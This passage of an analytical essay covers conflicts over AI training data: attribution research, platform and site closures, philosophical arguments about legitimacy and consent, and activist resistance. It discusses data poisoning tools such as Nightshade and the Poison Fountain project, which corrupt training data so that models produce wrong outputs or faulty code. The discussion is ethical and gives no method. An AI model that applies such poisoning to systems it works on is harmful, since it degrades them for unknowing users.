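For other purposes, developers can generate their own material. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small language model released in December 2024, on a mixture that was about 40% synthetic text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming problems, without giving it worked examples to imitate. But R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on human writing, and the models that generated Phi-4's synthetic text were also trained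 on human writing. These methods reduce the need for new human text, but developers still benefit from the human text they have already used. The methods also help less with illustration, because images are harder to check than answers to mathematics or programming problems.

### When nobody's work made the difference

A creator might hope to be paid each time a model draws on her work, which would require tracing each generated image back to her. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested whether this is possible for the kind of image generator that artists worry about.

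Dai and Gifford asked what a model would have produced if it had not been trained on a particular picture or artist's work. Answering this directly means training a new model for every source removed. They instead built each generator from separate components, typically 22, and trained each component on a different selection of the data, so that each source was used in a unique combination of components. Assigning each source to 11 of the 22 would allow 705,432 combinations, more than enough for their largest dataset. To remove an artist, they switched off every component trained on her work, then generated the image again from the same random noise.

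For a generated image $y$, they measure the largest change that removing any one source $i$ can cause:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\ d\big(y,\,y_{-i}\big)$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the image the model produces without source $i$, and $d$ measures how different two images are. If this number, the counterfactual radius, is close to zero, no single source made much difference.

Across 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the dataset grew, whether a source was one picture, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. In a test on black-and-white handwritten digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever source the researchers removed. Switching off components might itself distort the results, so Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small datasets and found the same decline.

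Looking for the training picture most similar to the output doesn't solve the problem, because that picture became less likely to have influenced the output as datasets grew.

The finding weakens the case for royalties on each image, but it is less relevant to what artists are owed collectively. In one example, the model had trained on works by 744 artists. Even if removing any one artist's work changes nothing, removing the work of all 744 could, since the model would then have no art to learn from. Dai and Gifford (2024) say in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the work, that they didn't consider removing several sources at once.

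One test is less encouraging for groups. Dai and Gifford divided a dataset of digits into 96 parts and always removed one whole part. The share removed therefore stayed the same as the dataset grew, but the radius still shrank. If this holds for larger models, a group that keeps a steady 1% of the data will lose influence over individual images as developers collect more.

The results may not apply to the imitation that illustrators complain about most. A model fine-tuned on 20 pictures by one artist would have no fine-tuning data without her work. A large generator may also depend on her pictures when a user types her name, but the tests with text prompts used photographs of celebrities and did not cover artists' names.

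In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says the findings raise questions about fair use and how authors get paid. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann expects courts to need other ways of assessing copying. An owner can still claim that the developer copied her work for training, because that claim doesn't depend on any output. MIT also notes that nobody knows whether the same decline occurs in language models.

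*A Human-Centric Framework* argues that better attribution could help creators organise and bargain. For large image models, a shared payment that doesn't depend on attribution looks more realistic. Creative Commons has proposed one version to the European Commission, a levy that would fund open information. The levy wouldn't give individual creators a right to payment, so an illustrator might receive nothing.

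### How platforms respond

Artists have had quicker results against the platforms that host their work than against developers. In December 2022, users of the portfolio site ArtStation filled its pages with copies of an image opposing AI-generated art. The site first took down some of the copies, then introduced a "NoAI" tag for artists who refuse training. Foley (2026) reports in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that the site was taking further action in September 2026, though some artists thought there was an easier solution.

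In June 2024, after customers feared that Adobe would train AI on their files, the company promised not to and rewrote its terms of use. That month, artists angry about Meta's plans to train on Instagram posts moved to Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI images and offers Glaze. Cara grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in a week. The artists' move is an example of the third form of data leverage, giving data to a competitor.

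Platforms respond because they need the artists as customers. A new tag or clause is easy for them to add and may not stop outside scrapers. A platform can also use the same control to sell its users' work, as Reddit did.

### What closure costs other people

In 2023 Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its posts. Its chief executive said Reddit shouldn't give the value of those posts to some of the world's largest companies for free. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive that academics had used for hundreds of studies. That summer, X briefly required visitors to log in to read any post, which Elon Musk blamed on scraping.

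In July 2024 Reddit blocked search crawlers whose operators hadn't accepted its terms. Google, which was paying for Reddit's data, continued to show new posts. Reddit said the block had nothing to do with the Google deal, but whatever the reason, people using Bing or DuckDuckGo could no longer find new Reddit posts there.

The Internet Archive has lost access to some sites because of scraping by AI companies. In August 2025 Reddit limited the Archive's Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page, saying AI companies had been collecting posts from the archived copies. The New York Times has also blocked the Archive's crawler. If a newspaper later changes or deletes an article, historians and courts may have no independent copy.

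In her Techdirt article, Tori Noble of the EFF expects new technical standards to make this worse. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing cryptographic identification for crawlers. It would help sites stop impostors, and pay-per-crawl depends on something like it. But a site could also use it to admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on that list. Noble argues that this would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't pay, as well as critics and competitors the site dislikes.

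Large developers can afford the charges. A licence costing \$20 million a year is a small expense for Amazon but more than most university laboratories could spend on all their research. Established companies also have data they crawled before the restrictions, which newcomers can't collect today. Owners who close their sites to protest against the largest AI companies may therefore protect those companies from competition.

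In his brief funded by Meta, Biga argues against requiring permission for every work on broader economic grounds. If every owner can refuse, he says, so many people hold a veto that nobody can use the material well, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He estimates that an opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of additional EU output by 2035, compared with requiring prior permission. The estimate assumes that a permission requirement would substantially slow AI development, which is the point in dispute. His argument about vetoes is stronger, since nobody could negotiate separately with the owners of billions of pages, but collective licences would also reduce that problem.

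Publishers and artists reply that AI companies caused the closures by taking their work without paying. Newspapers used to let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers. A chatbot that answers from an article may send none, and its crawlers add to the cost of running the site. On this view, the EFF is asking owners to keep supplying a public good after AI companies made it unaffordable. Noble accepts that many of the publishers' economic worries are understandable.

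The reply explains why owners close their sites, but it doesn't justify every block. Blocking an AI company's crawler protects what a newspaper sells, but blocking the Archive does so only if AI companies are collecting the articles there. Even then, the newspaper could ask the Archive to store pages now and release them later. Creative Commons favours this kind of compromise, in which owners may set conditions on access as long as public-interest uses stay protected. Somebody would still have to decide which crawlers qualify, and AI companies with research departments would apply too.

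## Does training without consent lack legitimacy?

Artists who call AI training theft are making a moral accusation as well as a legal one. A court ruling that the training is lawful doesn't settle whether it is morally justified, and neither does a poll in which most people say they don't mind. Whether AI training is lawful, whether it is morally justified and whether the people affected accept it are separate questions that may have different answers.

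### Lawful, rightful and accepted

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political theory, starts with two questions, why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Sociologists mostly study the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if its subjects believed in it, whether because of tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in the legality of its rules. By that standard, a regime can become legitimate through propaganda that persuades its subjects to believe in it.

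Philosophers usually ask whether people should accept the power, whatever they happen to believe. John Locke argued in 1690 that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting, expressly or tacitly. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz instead thought an authority was justified if following its directions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would.

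The political theorist David Beetham tried to connect the two approaches. *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) sets three tests for legitimacy: power has to follow established rules, the rules have to fit beliefs that the powerful and the less powerful share, and the less powerful have to show their consent through their actions.

AI training gets mixed results on Beetham's tests. It follows the rules in some countries but may break them in others. Most people who publish their work believe that others may read and learn from it, but they disagree about whether this extends to a company copying billions of works. In practice, some owners sell licences, while others sue, block crawlers or poison their pictures.

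### Does a private company need legitimacy?

Companies make most of their decisions without needing legitimacy in this sense. A furniture maker doesn't need a rival's consent to put it out of business by selling better chairs. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) contrasts voters, who elect governments, with consumers, who validate companies through purchases. Developers could say their customers have validated them. But an illustrator whose drawings they trained on may not be a customer, and even if she is, cancelling her subscription won't undo the training.

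*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) gives a more exact test, which asks what people use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. The last two questions matter most when someone governs, which for Lazar means settling, applying and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. He makes an exception for people acting within a domain that is properly theirs alone, such as a novelist deciding how her book ends. Developers might claim this exception because they train models on their own computers. But developers and data owners disagree about whether other people's work belongs in a developer's own domain, so the exception can't settle their dispute.

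Lazar is mainly concerned with companies' power over the people who use their systems. Abiri (2026) shares this concern in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that AI systems already govern by ranking speech and filtering job applicants, and that doing this well doesn't give a company the authority to do it. For example, Meta's Oversight Board issues reasoned decisions on which posts may stay up. Abiri thinks these decisions can justify how Meta uses its power, but can't justify Meta having it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) also calls for public oversight of private systems, because companies increasingly shape the information that societies rely on.

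These arguments apply better to the rules developers make about copying than to the copying of a drawing, which they don't show to be an act of government. Developers have decided that silence means permission, which signals count as a refusal, and from what date they count. When Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a common training signal in October 2026, they set a norm for websites everywhere before the standards body had approved one. Nobody has to use the signal, but if a site doesn't, its pages may end up in a training set. This is a mild form of governing, so it needs some justification, though less than a state's power to imprison people.

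### The case against training without consent

Critics of unlicensed training rarely spell out their argument in full. It can be put like this:

1. Developers exercise significant power over the people whose work they train on.
2. Such power is legitimate only if those people consent, a fair procedure authorises it, or it benefits them enough to justify it.
3. Opt-outs and lawsuits provide neither consent nor a fair procedure, and most owners haven't benefited enough.
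4. AI development is therefore illegitimate to the extent that it depends on their work.

The conclusion doesn't apply to a model trained only on licensed or very old material. It also doesn't imply that people should stop using existing models, since compensation might be a better remedy.

Judge Alsup's comparison of training to a reader learning to write counts against the claim about power. A student who copies paintings in a museum has no power over the painters and needs no permission. Judge Chhabria replied that no student can flood a market. That explains the harm, but not why speed and scale should change what anyone is allowed to do.

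Lazar says a practice has an "accidental virtue" when a practical limitation produces a moral benefit without anyone planning it. Insurance, for example, makes lucky people support unlucky ones because nobody can tell in advance who will be unlucky. If genetic tests could tell them apart, society would have to arrange that support on purpose. Lazar doesn't apply the idea to training, but it fits. Imitating a painter used to take years of practice, so she could let everyone study her pictures and still face few imitators. Fine-tuning a model on her pictures can now take 20 minutes, so she no longer has that protection when she shares them as freely.

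This gives society a reason to reconsider the rules, but it doesn't establish that every owner has a right to refuse. Photography destroyed much of the trade in painted portraits, and few people think photographers should have asked the painters first. Illustrators have a better case than those painters because an image generator, unlike a camera, has to train on pictures. But a large generator probably doesn't need any particular illustrator's pictures, as Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest. An illustrator therefore has a stronger claim as a member of a group than on her own.

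Another objection is that copyright has never let owners veto every use. Critics may quote a book and comedians may parody it even if the author refuses. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a Texas Law Review note about social media posts, looks for a moral basis for stronger rights in two theories of property. Locke thought that people come to own things by working on them, as long as they leave enough for others. This supports paying creators for their labour, though perhaps no more than their costs. Locke's theory fits drawings awkwardly, because a million people can use a drawing without using it up. The other theory treats a work as part of its maker's personality, which gives her a reason to refuse even a generous offer. Publishers who want licence fees can rely on Locke, but an illustrator who wants her work left out of training needs the personality theory.

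The legal scholars Oren Bracha and Talha Syed object that self-expression requires control over making a work, not over what people do with it after publication. The note replies that creators find training repugnant, and that this justifies a right to exclude it. But novelists also find some reviews repugnant, and that doesn't give them a right to block those reviews. Owners would do better to drop the claim to a general veto, accept that some uses need no permission, and ask who decided that training is one of them.

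Developers can also point to widely shared benefits. Models help people write, program and do research, and illustrators gain from medical advances like everyone else. Such benefits don't easily satisfy Raz's theory, which requires an authority to serve the same person it directs. If Mignon Zakuga loses a book cover commission, the publisher's saving doesn't benefit her. But Raz's theory is about authorities that give directions, so it applies only loosely to developers.

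A utilitarian would add up everyone's gains and losses, and the total may well favour AI. But to justify taking work without permission, developers would also have to show that they couldn't have achieved most of the benefit while paying for the work or using less of it. Lazar adds that good results don't justify unaccountable governing power outside rare emergencies, because the people subject to it remain at risk even if it has turned out well so far.

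Data owners don't speak for the public. Readers, archivists and small developers have an interest in open material, and owners themselves disagree. News Corp sells its archive for training, and some Wikipedia editors want models to learn from their edits. Owners' objections alone therefore aren't enough to show that AI development as a whole is illegitimate. But owners can still complain about how developers treat them, even if most people like the products, because those people can't waive the owners' claims for them.

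### Can a legislature consent on everyone's behalf?

Lazar's theory leaves room for training without individual consent, because he traces the authority to govern to the community acting through democratic procedures. A. John Simmons, a philosopher in Locke's tradition, is stricter. He thinks a state can do a great deal of good and still have no right to rule someone who never agreed to it. In practice, though, most people accept that a parliament may tax those who voted against it, or make them sell land for a railway at a fair price. If so, it can presumably also let developers copy drawings without the artists' consent.

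Some parliaments have done so. Japan's passed its exception in 2018, and the EU adopted one with a right to object in 2019. Illustrators there may dislike these laws, but they had the same say in them as other voters. They can argue that lawmakers weren't thinking of image generators at the time. Szpunar reads the EU exception as covering training anyway. But in March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution that judged existing law insufficient, which suggests that its current members wouldn't grant the same permission.

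The US Congress has never voted on AI training. Judges apply the fair use test that Congress wrote into copyright law in 1976. This procedure is lawful and gives both sides a hearing, but only after the copying has happened and only for owners who can afford to sue. In Britain, owners won the political argument when the government shelved its proposed copyright exception, but developers can avoid the result by training abroad.

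A vote also has less authority over people who had no part in it. LAION collected its links from sites around the world, so an illustrator in Nairobi may have had her work copied under rules made in Washington or Brussels, where nobody represents her. Developers don't need her permission if a legislature that represents her has fairly decided that they can use her work without it. If none has, they need some other justification, and they usually cite the opt-out.

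### Is silence consent?

In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will move to Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Their silence counts as consent because everyone knew he was asking, had time to answer, could object easily and without suffering much for it, and knew when the time for objections would end.

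AI opt-outs fall short on almost every condition. Many owners, including most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, don't know they are being asked. Developers had also collected billions of pages before they published the names of their training crawlers, so the time to object had partly passed before they announced it.

Objecting is also hard work. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, point out that an owner can't find every copy of her work online or opt out of every AI system, and that she has to keep up as the technology changes. A site that blocks Googlebot to stop training also disappears from Google Search. Even then, the objection may have no effect. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of captioned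 images.

A data owner who changes her mind can't take her work out of a finished model, and developers may use that model's output as synthetic data to train the next one. Hutiri and colleagues note that after a generation or two, nobody can trace whose work made the synthetic data possible, and they conclude that "opt-out means opt-in by default".

Defenders of opt-outs can reply that many silent owners really don't mind, and that requiring prior permission wrongly counts them as refusing. How many silent owners object depends on two numbers. Let $p$ be the share of all owners who object, and $a$ the share of those objectors who actually opt out. If nobody else opts out, then:

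$$P(\text{objects}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)}$$

A University of Cambridge survey released in November 2025 gives a figure for $p$. Of 258 published novelists in Britain, 93% said they would "probably" or "definitely" opt out if the government introduced an opt-out. Liu and colleagues' survey suggests an upper limit for $a$, since the 59% of artists who had never heard of robots.txt couldn't use it. Even if all the others did, $a$ would be 0.41:

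$$\frac{0.93\times 0.59}{0.93\times 0.59+0.07}\approx 0.89$$

So almost nine in ten silent owners would object. This is a rough illustration, because it combines British novelists with a different group of artists, and worried people are more likely to answer surveys about AI. If only half of all owners objected, the figure for silent owners would be 37%. A developer might fairly take silence as a sign of indifference from people who post hotel reviews, but can infer very little from the silence of a professional novelist.

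Asking first would solve many of these problems, but not all. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can agree to training but can't meaningfully agree to the countless outputs it might make possible. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) raised a similar problem. Almost all thought AI couldn't yet replace them, but many worried about later versions, so permission given now might harm them later. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, including after they left the company.

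Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, propose asking for permission each time someone uses the model. An owner would set conditions, such as allowing parodies but not advertisements, and software would check each prompt against them and refuse any use the owner hadn't permitted. This could help a musician or illustrator whose name appears in prompts, but it would do less for someone whose work helped a model learn to draw hands, because no prompt mentions her. It also requires the same kind of trust as opt-outs, because developers must run the checks honestly. Such a system would be commercially useful to Sony, which owns a large music catalogue.

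Opt-outs might come closer to consent if a fair public procedure governed them. Abiri wants rules made by institutions that people already recognise as authoritative, explained in terms they understand, and open to challenge before an impartial reviewer. Current arrangements do poorly by these standards. Few illustrators have heard of the IETF, robots.txt looks like computer code, and owners have no quick way to appeal when a company ignores their opt-out signal.

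### Judging the resisters by the same standard

An illustrator who applies Glaze to her drawings changes only her own files, so she governs nobody and needs no one's consent. The changes affect only people who train AI on the drawings. Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability AI, called Glaze her "mace and…ax", Brown Political Review reports, but people carry mace to defend themselves against attackers.

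Poisoning needs more justification. Thomson and Angus (2023), in *Data poisoning*, suggest seeing it as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. In their example, a user asks a poisoned model for a red balloon and gets an egg. That user is a third party who probably had no say in how the developer collected its data. If the poison works, the poisoner exercises a little power over strangers without their knowledge, much as she accuses the developer of doing.

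She can't defend herself by saying that one picture does no noticeable harm, because Nightshade is meant to work when thousands of people use it. Its users can't claim that their combined effect puts pressure on developers and then ignore that effect when somebody asks about harm. The better defence is that the harm is minor, like the harm from an egg, and easy to see. People who supply subtly faulty code can't use that defence.

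Some supporters defend data poisoning as civil disobedience. An April 2026 essay from The Conversation, republished by Stuff, argues that poisoning may qualify if companies, with state approval, damage people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work. The essay places poisoning in a tradition of sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. It quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience a stabilising device in a constitutional system.

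Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience are hard for data poisoners to meet. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his main work, defines it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law". It usually aims to change laws or government policies by appealing to the majority's sense of justice. Participants act openly, give fair notice, and accept the legal consequences, which shows respect for the legal system as a whole. Rawls also wants them to try normal political appeals in good faith first. He would reserve civil disobedience for clear injustices, mainly violations of equal basic liberties, and leave most disputes about economic fairness to ordinary politics because reasonable people disagree about the facts.

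| Act | Openness | Consequences | Main aim | Others at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazing a portfolio | Artists often announce it | Little legal risk | Protect one's own style | Almost nobody |
| Posting Nightshade pictures | The tool is public, but the pictures needn't carry a label | No known case | Make licences cheaper than scraping | Users of image generators |
| Running Poison Fountain | The aim is public, but the members are anonymous | Members avoid them by staying anonymous | Damage AI systems | Anyone who relies on faulty code |
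| Defacing one's own Stack Overflow answers | Done under the user's account | The site suspended accounts | Protest against the deal with OpenAI | Programmers looking for answers |

Using Glaze probably breaks no law, so it isn't disobedience. Poison Fountain is closer to what Rawls calls militant action. A militant thinks appealing to the majority is pointless, tries to force a change and may avoid punishment. Rawls says such action is sometimes justified but doesn't examine when. The Stack Overflow users come closest to his picture of someone who protests openly and bears the consequences, although they broke a website's rules rather than a law and targeted a company.

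Owners who poison their data also struggle to show that normal appeals have failed. British creators persuaded their government to shelve its proposal, the European Commission is reviewing copyright law, and American courts are still hearing owners' cases. An American illustrator who never registered her work can argue more plausibly than most that the legal route is closed to her.

Many philosophers consider Rawls's definition too strict. *Civil disobedience* (2015), a reference entry on Rawls, calls it one of the narrowest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes several ways of relaxing it. Kimberley Brownlee and William Scheuerman allow people to act in secret if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking secret documents. An artist could do the same by posting a Nightshade picture and later saying so. Robin Celikates and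 a co-author count some of the hacker group Anonymous's playful attacks on websites as civil disobedience, so PoisonAI's pranksters might qualify too. Others don't think people who risk very long prison sentences must accept punishment.

Candice Delmas calls covert acts uncivil but doesn't assume that they are wrong. One of her examples is tree-spiking, in which environmental activists drive metal spikes into trees, more to prevent logging than to communicate. The spikes can injure a sawmill worker who had no part in the decision. Data poisoning is more like tree-spiking than a sit-in, because it works best when nobody notices it. Calling it uncivil makes it easier to see the important questions of how bad the wrong being resisted is, whether the poison does anything about it, and who gets hurt.

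### Obfuscation as a weapon of the weak

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's work on obfuscation offers another defence of the resisters. Obfuscation means adding noise that resembles real data, which makes the data less useful to whoever collects them. TrackMeNot, a browser plug-in that Nissenbaum helped develop, hides a person's searches among fake ones. *The Fantasy of Opting Out* argues that people can refuse most data collection in theory, but that they lose a lot by doing so and the loss is growing. An illustrator who can avoid scraping only by taking down her portfolio is in the same position. Brunton and Nissenbaum also see some value in the "mere gesture" of registering refusal, even if it achieves little else.

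In *Obfuscation*, Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that people who obfuscate data need a legitimate aim and proportionate means. They should also ask whether everyone can use the same method and whether people who don't use it end up worse off. Glaze does fairly well on these questions because it is free, though a mimic who gives up on one artist may turn to another who hasn't cloaked her work. Brunton and Nissenbaum think polluting a dataset is wrong only if the dataset's integrity matters more than what the polluter is protecting. By that test, polluting a public-health database would usually be wrong. Whether it is wrong to pollute a collection of scraped art depends partly on whether the collector had any right to it.

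*Remain in light*, a review in Radical Philosophy, picks out two arguments from the book it reviews. One uses Rawls's maximin principle, under which society should prefer the arrangement that leaves the worst-off people in the best position. The other comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person treats them well. Illustrators can reasonably say that they depend in this way on companies that may change their crawler rules at any time.

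The maximin argument is less reliable for resisters, because the worst-off person isn't always the data owner. When a publisher uses a font that makes screen readers read out nonsense, blind readers lose more than the publisher gains. If Disney poisoned its pictures of Cinderella, it would be hard to consider Disney the weak party. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds that Brunton and Nissenbaum overstate the need for obfuscation and understate its drawbacks, but agrees that it suits people with little visible power. That assessment seems about right for poisoning in particular.

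Lazar thinks people need some way to resist those who govern them when official checks fail, and that choosing not to resist shows at least minimal endorsement. If Glaze worked reliably and every illustrator could use it easily, an illustrator's decision not to use it would be some evidence of her wishes. Noisy upscaling and LightShed make Glaze less reliable, so they also weaken any argument that owners who don't resist have accepted training.

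### What resistance says about trust

Surveys suggest that creators object mainly to the terms of training. In the Cambridge study, 86% of the 332 novelists, literary agents and publishing staff surveyed preferred an opt-in system, in which developers would have to get permission and pay for it. Almost half of the novelists wanted an industry body, such as a writers' union, to handle licensing. People who want a licensing body expect some training to go ahead, and many would probably accept it if they were asked and paid.

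The wider public seems to lean the same way, but how strongly is less clear. The Texas Law Review note cites an American study in which large majorities wanted AI companies to compensate the creators of training data. The note warns that the group behind the study isn't a neutral pollster, because it seeks political solutions to catastrophic risks from AI. People who say companies should pay may also change their minds if a question mentions higher prices or fewer small competitors.

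Companies that sell to artists have responded to the distrust. The makers of the drawing app Procreate went further than Adobe and advertised their opposition to generative AI, calling it "built on a foundation of theft".

Artists who use Glaze or Nightshade often do so because they don't expect developers to respect a request not to train on their work. Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that this is too pessimistic about the big companies' crawlers, but artists have no way to check what happens to pages that companies have already collected or bought from someone else. Independent audits of training data would let them find out.

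Even perfect compliance might not win data owners over. Abiri's main point is that people can reject a well-behaved authority if they don't think it has the right to make the rules. In *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, Song makes the converse argument about states, that citizens who affirm a government in effect license it to use its power over them. AI companies could try to claim a similar license from their many users. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has affirmed, at most, that the chatbot is useful. She probably doesn't know whose recipes it was trained on or whether anyone asked their permission.

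## Do these disputes foreshadow a wider conflict over AI?

Many people besides data owners are in conflict with AI companies. By early October 2026, nearly 500 US towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Screenwriters and actors have gone on strike partly over AI, and protesters have gathered outside AI companies' offices. The artists who began using Glaze in 2023 could be seen as an early warning, since much of this happened afterwards.

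If the data disputes foreshadow a wider conflict over AI, rather than just coincide with other groups' anger, they should have come first, and the people involved or their methods should have turned up in later conflicts. The separate complaints should also be merging, and tactics should be getting harsher.

### What came before Glaze

Other disputes over AI came before the ones over data. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019. Residents of Zeewolde, a Dutch town, fought a planned Meta data centre until the company shelved it in 2022, a year before Glaze was released.

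Artists were early only in the narrower conflict over generative AI. They sued Stability AI in January 2023, four months before Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike. That order doesn't show that the lawsuit led to the strike, since both groups were reacting to image generators and chatbots released in 2022.

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in the same month as the artists' lawsuit because they were worried about cheating and wrong answers. They lifted the block in May. Schools that restrict chatbots are mostly concerned with what pupils learn, and would probably restrict them even if developers had licensed all their training data.

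### Strikes over AI

The Hollywood strikes are the best evidence that the data disputes are connected to a wider conflict over AI. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days. Under its new contract, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated. The contract didn't settle whether studios may train models on scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of its members. Its video game performers won similar protection in 2025 after a strike of almost 11 months.

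Some of the same people took part in both conflicts. The comedian Sarah Silverman, a SAG-AFTRA member, sued OpenAI and Meta over her book in July 2023, the month the actors' strike began. In October 2024, SAG-AFTRA joined thousands of writers, musicians and artists in signing a statement against unlicensed training.

Workers were striking over machines long before generative AI, so the actors and writers didn't borrow their method from data owners. Workers still strike over automation when they have no claim about training data, as US dockworkers did for three days in October 2024, partly over automated cranes.

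### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have won much more than data owners have. On 30 June, Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that US communities had adopted over 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them in 2026. Fourteen weeks later, Scripps News put the figure at nearly 500. If the two counts are comparable, communities were adopting about two a day. The total is still only a little over 1% of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, though many of those would never attract a data centre.

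New York adopted the first statewide moratorium, which covers the largest data centres, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that politicians in other states were hesitant to follow, but that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. In California, CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 local resolutions, moratoria or bans passed or proposed since June.

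Voters have backed the restrictions. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, of 47 local measures decided by 4 November 2026, of which the side that wanted tighter controls won 46. People in places that vote on data centres probably disliked them already, so the country as a whole may be less hostile. Even so, more than 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres, according to Martindale (2026), in *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers*, and Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, finds them unpopular across the political spectrum.

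Little of this opposition seems to come from the data disputes. Officials in the four cities Greenwood describes worry about electricity, water, noise, land and emissions, and none mentions training data. The idea of resisting spread from town to town. The Soufan Center (2026) explains that people read about polluted water and rising bills near existing data centres and tried to stop new ones in advance.

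Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega" facilities in November although it had no applications for them. A town can refuse a building permit that a developer still needs, whereas an illustrator can't recall copies of her work. This probably explains their different results better than any difference in anger.

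Many of the restrictions are temporary. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause. Chang describes communities using the time to review their policies and negotiate benefits, so at least some of them may accept a data centre on better terms.

### A coalition or a shared target?

Some writers already treat these complaints as one. In *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026), a British author objects within two paragraphs to unpaid training on books (including his own), data centres' use of energy and water, job losses, and the chance that AI kills everyone. The Monash University researchers whose essay Stuff republished suggest that data poisoning might be justified as a way to prevent mass unemployment, protect elections or limit environmental damage, none of which concerns who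 owns the data. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) was describing poisoning as a growing movement to make AI models less useful, a much broader aim than hiding one artist's style.

So one method has spread from the data disputes, at least in what people say about it. But merging complaints in an essay is easier than forming a coalition, in which groups agree on demands and support each other's campaigns even when that means giving something up. The table shows how hard it would be for these groups to agree.

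| Group | Main complaint | Would licences for training data satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers and record companies | Unpaid use of their catalogues | Mostly |
| Illustrators and novelists | Use without permission, and lost work | Some of them, if they could also refuse |
| Screenwriters and actors | Replacement by AI, and digital copies of performers | Only in part |
| Neighbours of data centres | Electricity bills, water and noise | No |
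| Poison Fountain | Machine intelligence itself | No |

Landymore reports that Poison Fountain's anonymous source calls the project a weapon. An artist who wants payment, however, needs AI companies to stay in business, and News Corp, which sells its archive to OpenAI, would lose a customer if Poison Fountain succeeded.

People protest against AI companies for varied reasons too. In September 2025 a man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco because he feared that advanced AI would be catastrophic. The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly over a political donation by OpenAI's president. The Pew Research Center report *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) includes a photograph of people demonstrating outside OpenAI's London offices on 28 February 2026.

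A few people connect the causes. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt argued in 2023 that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on, and in 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. For now, though, artists' organisations and residents' groups mostly share a target rather than demands. There is no well-known case of an artists' organisation campaigning for a data-centre ban, or of a residents' group demanding that AI companies get consent for training.

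These groups may also share a complaint about consent. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, mentions workers and communities who "have not consented to host the costs of AI development". An illustrator could similarly object that she never consented to the use of her drawings. Any coalition will probably form around who gets to decide, because the groups disagree about what the decision should be.

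### Arrests, break-ins and attacks

Most protest against AI is lawful, and many of the arrests have been for minor offences. By early August 2026, at least 37 people had been arrested in the United States that year for protesting against data centres, most of them while acting peacefully (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests at public meetings, but also threats against local officials. The Soufan Center, which monitors such threats, found that explicit and credible ones made up only a fraction of the content opposing data centres.

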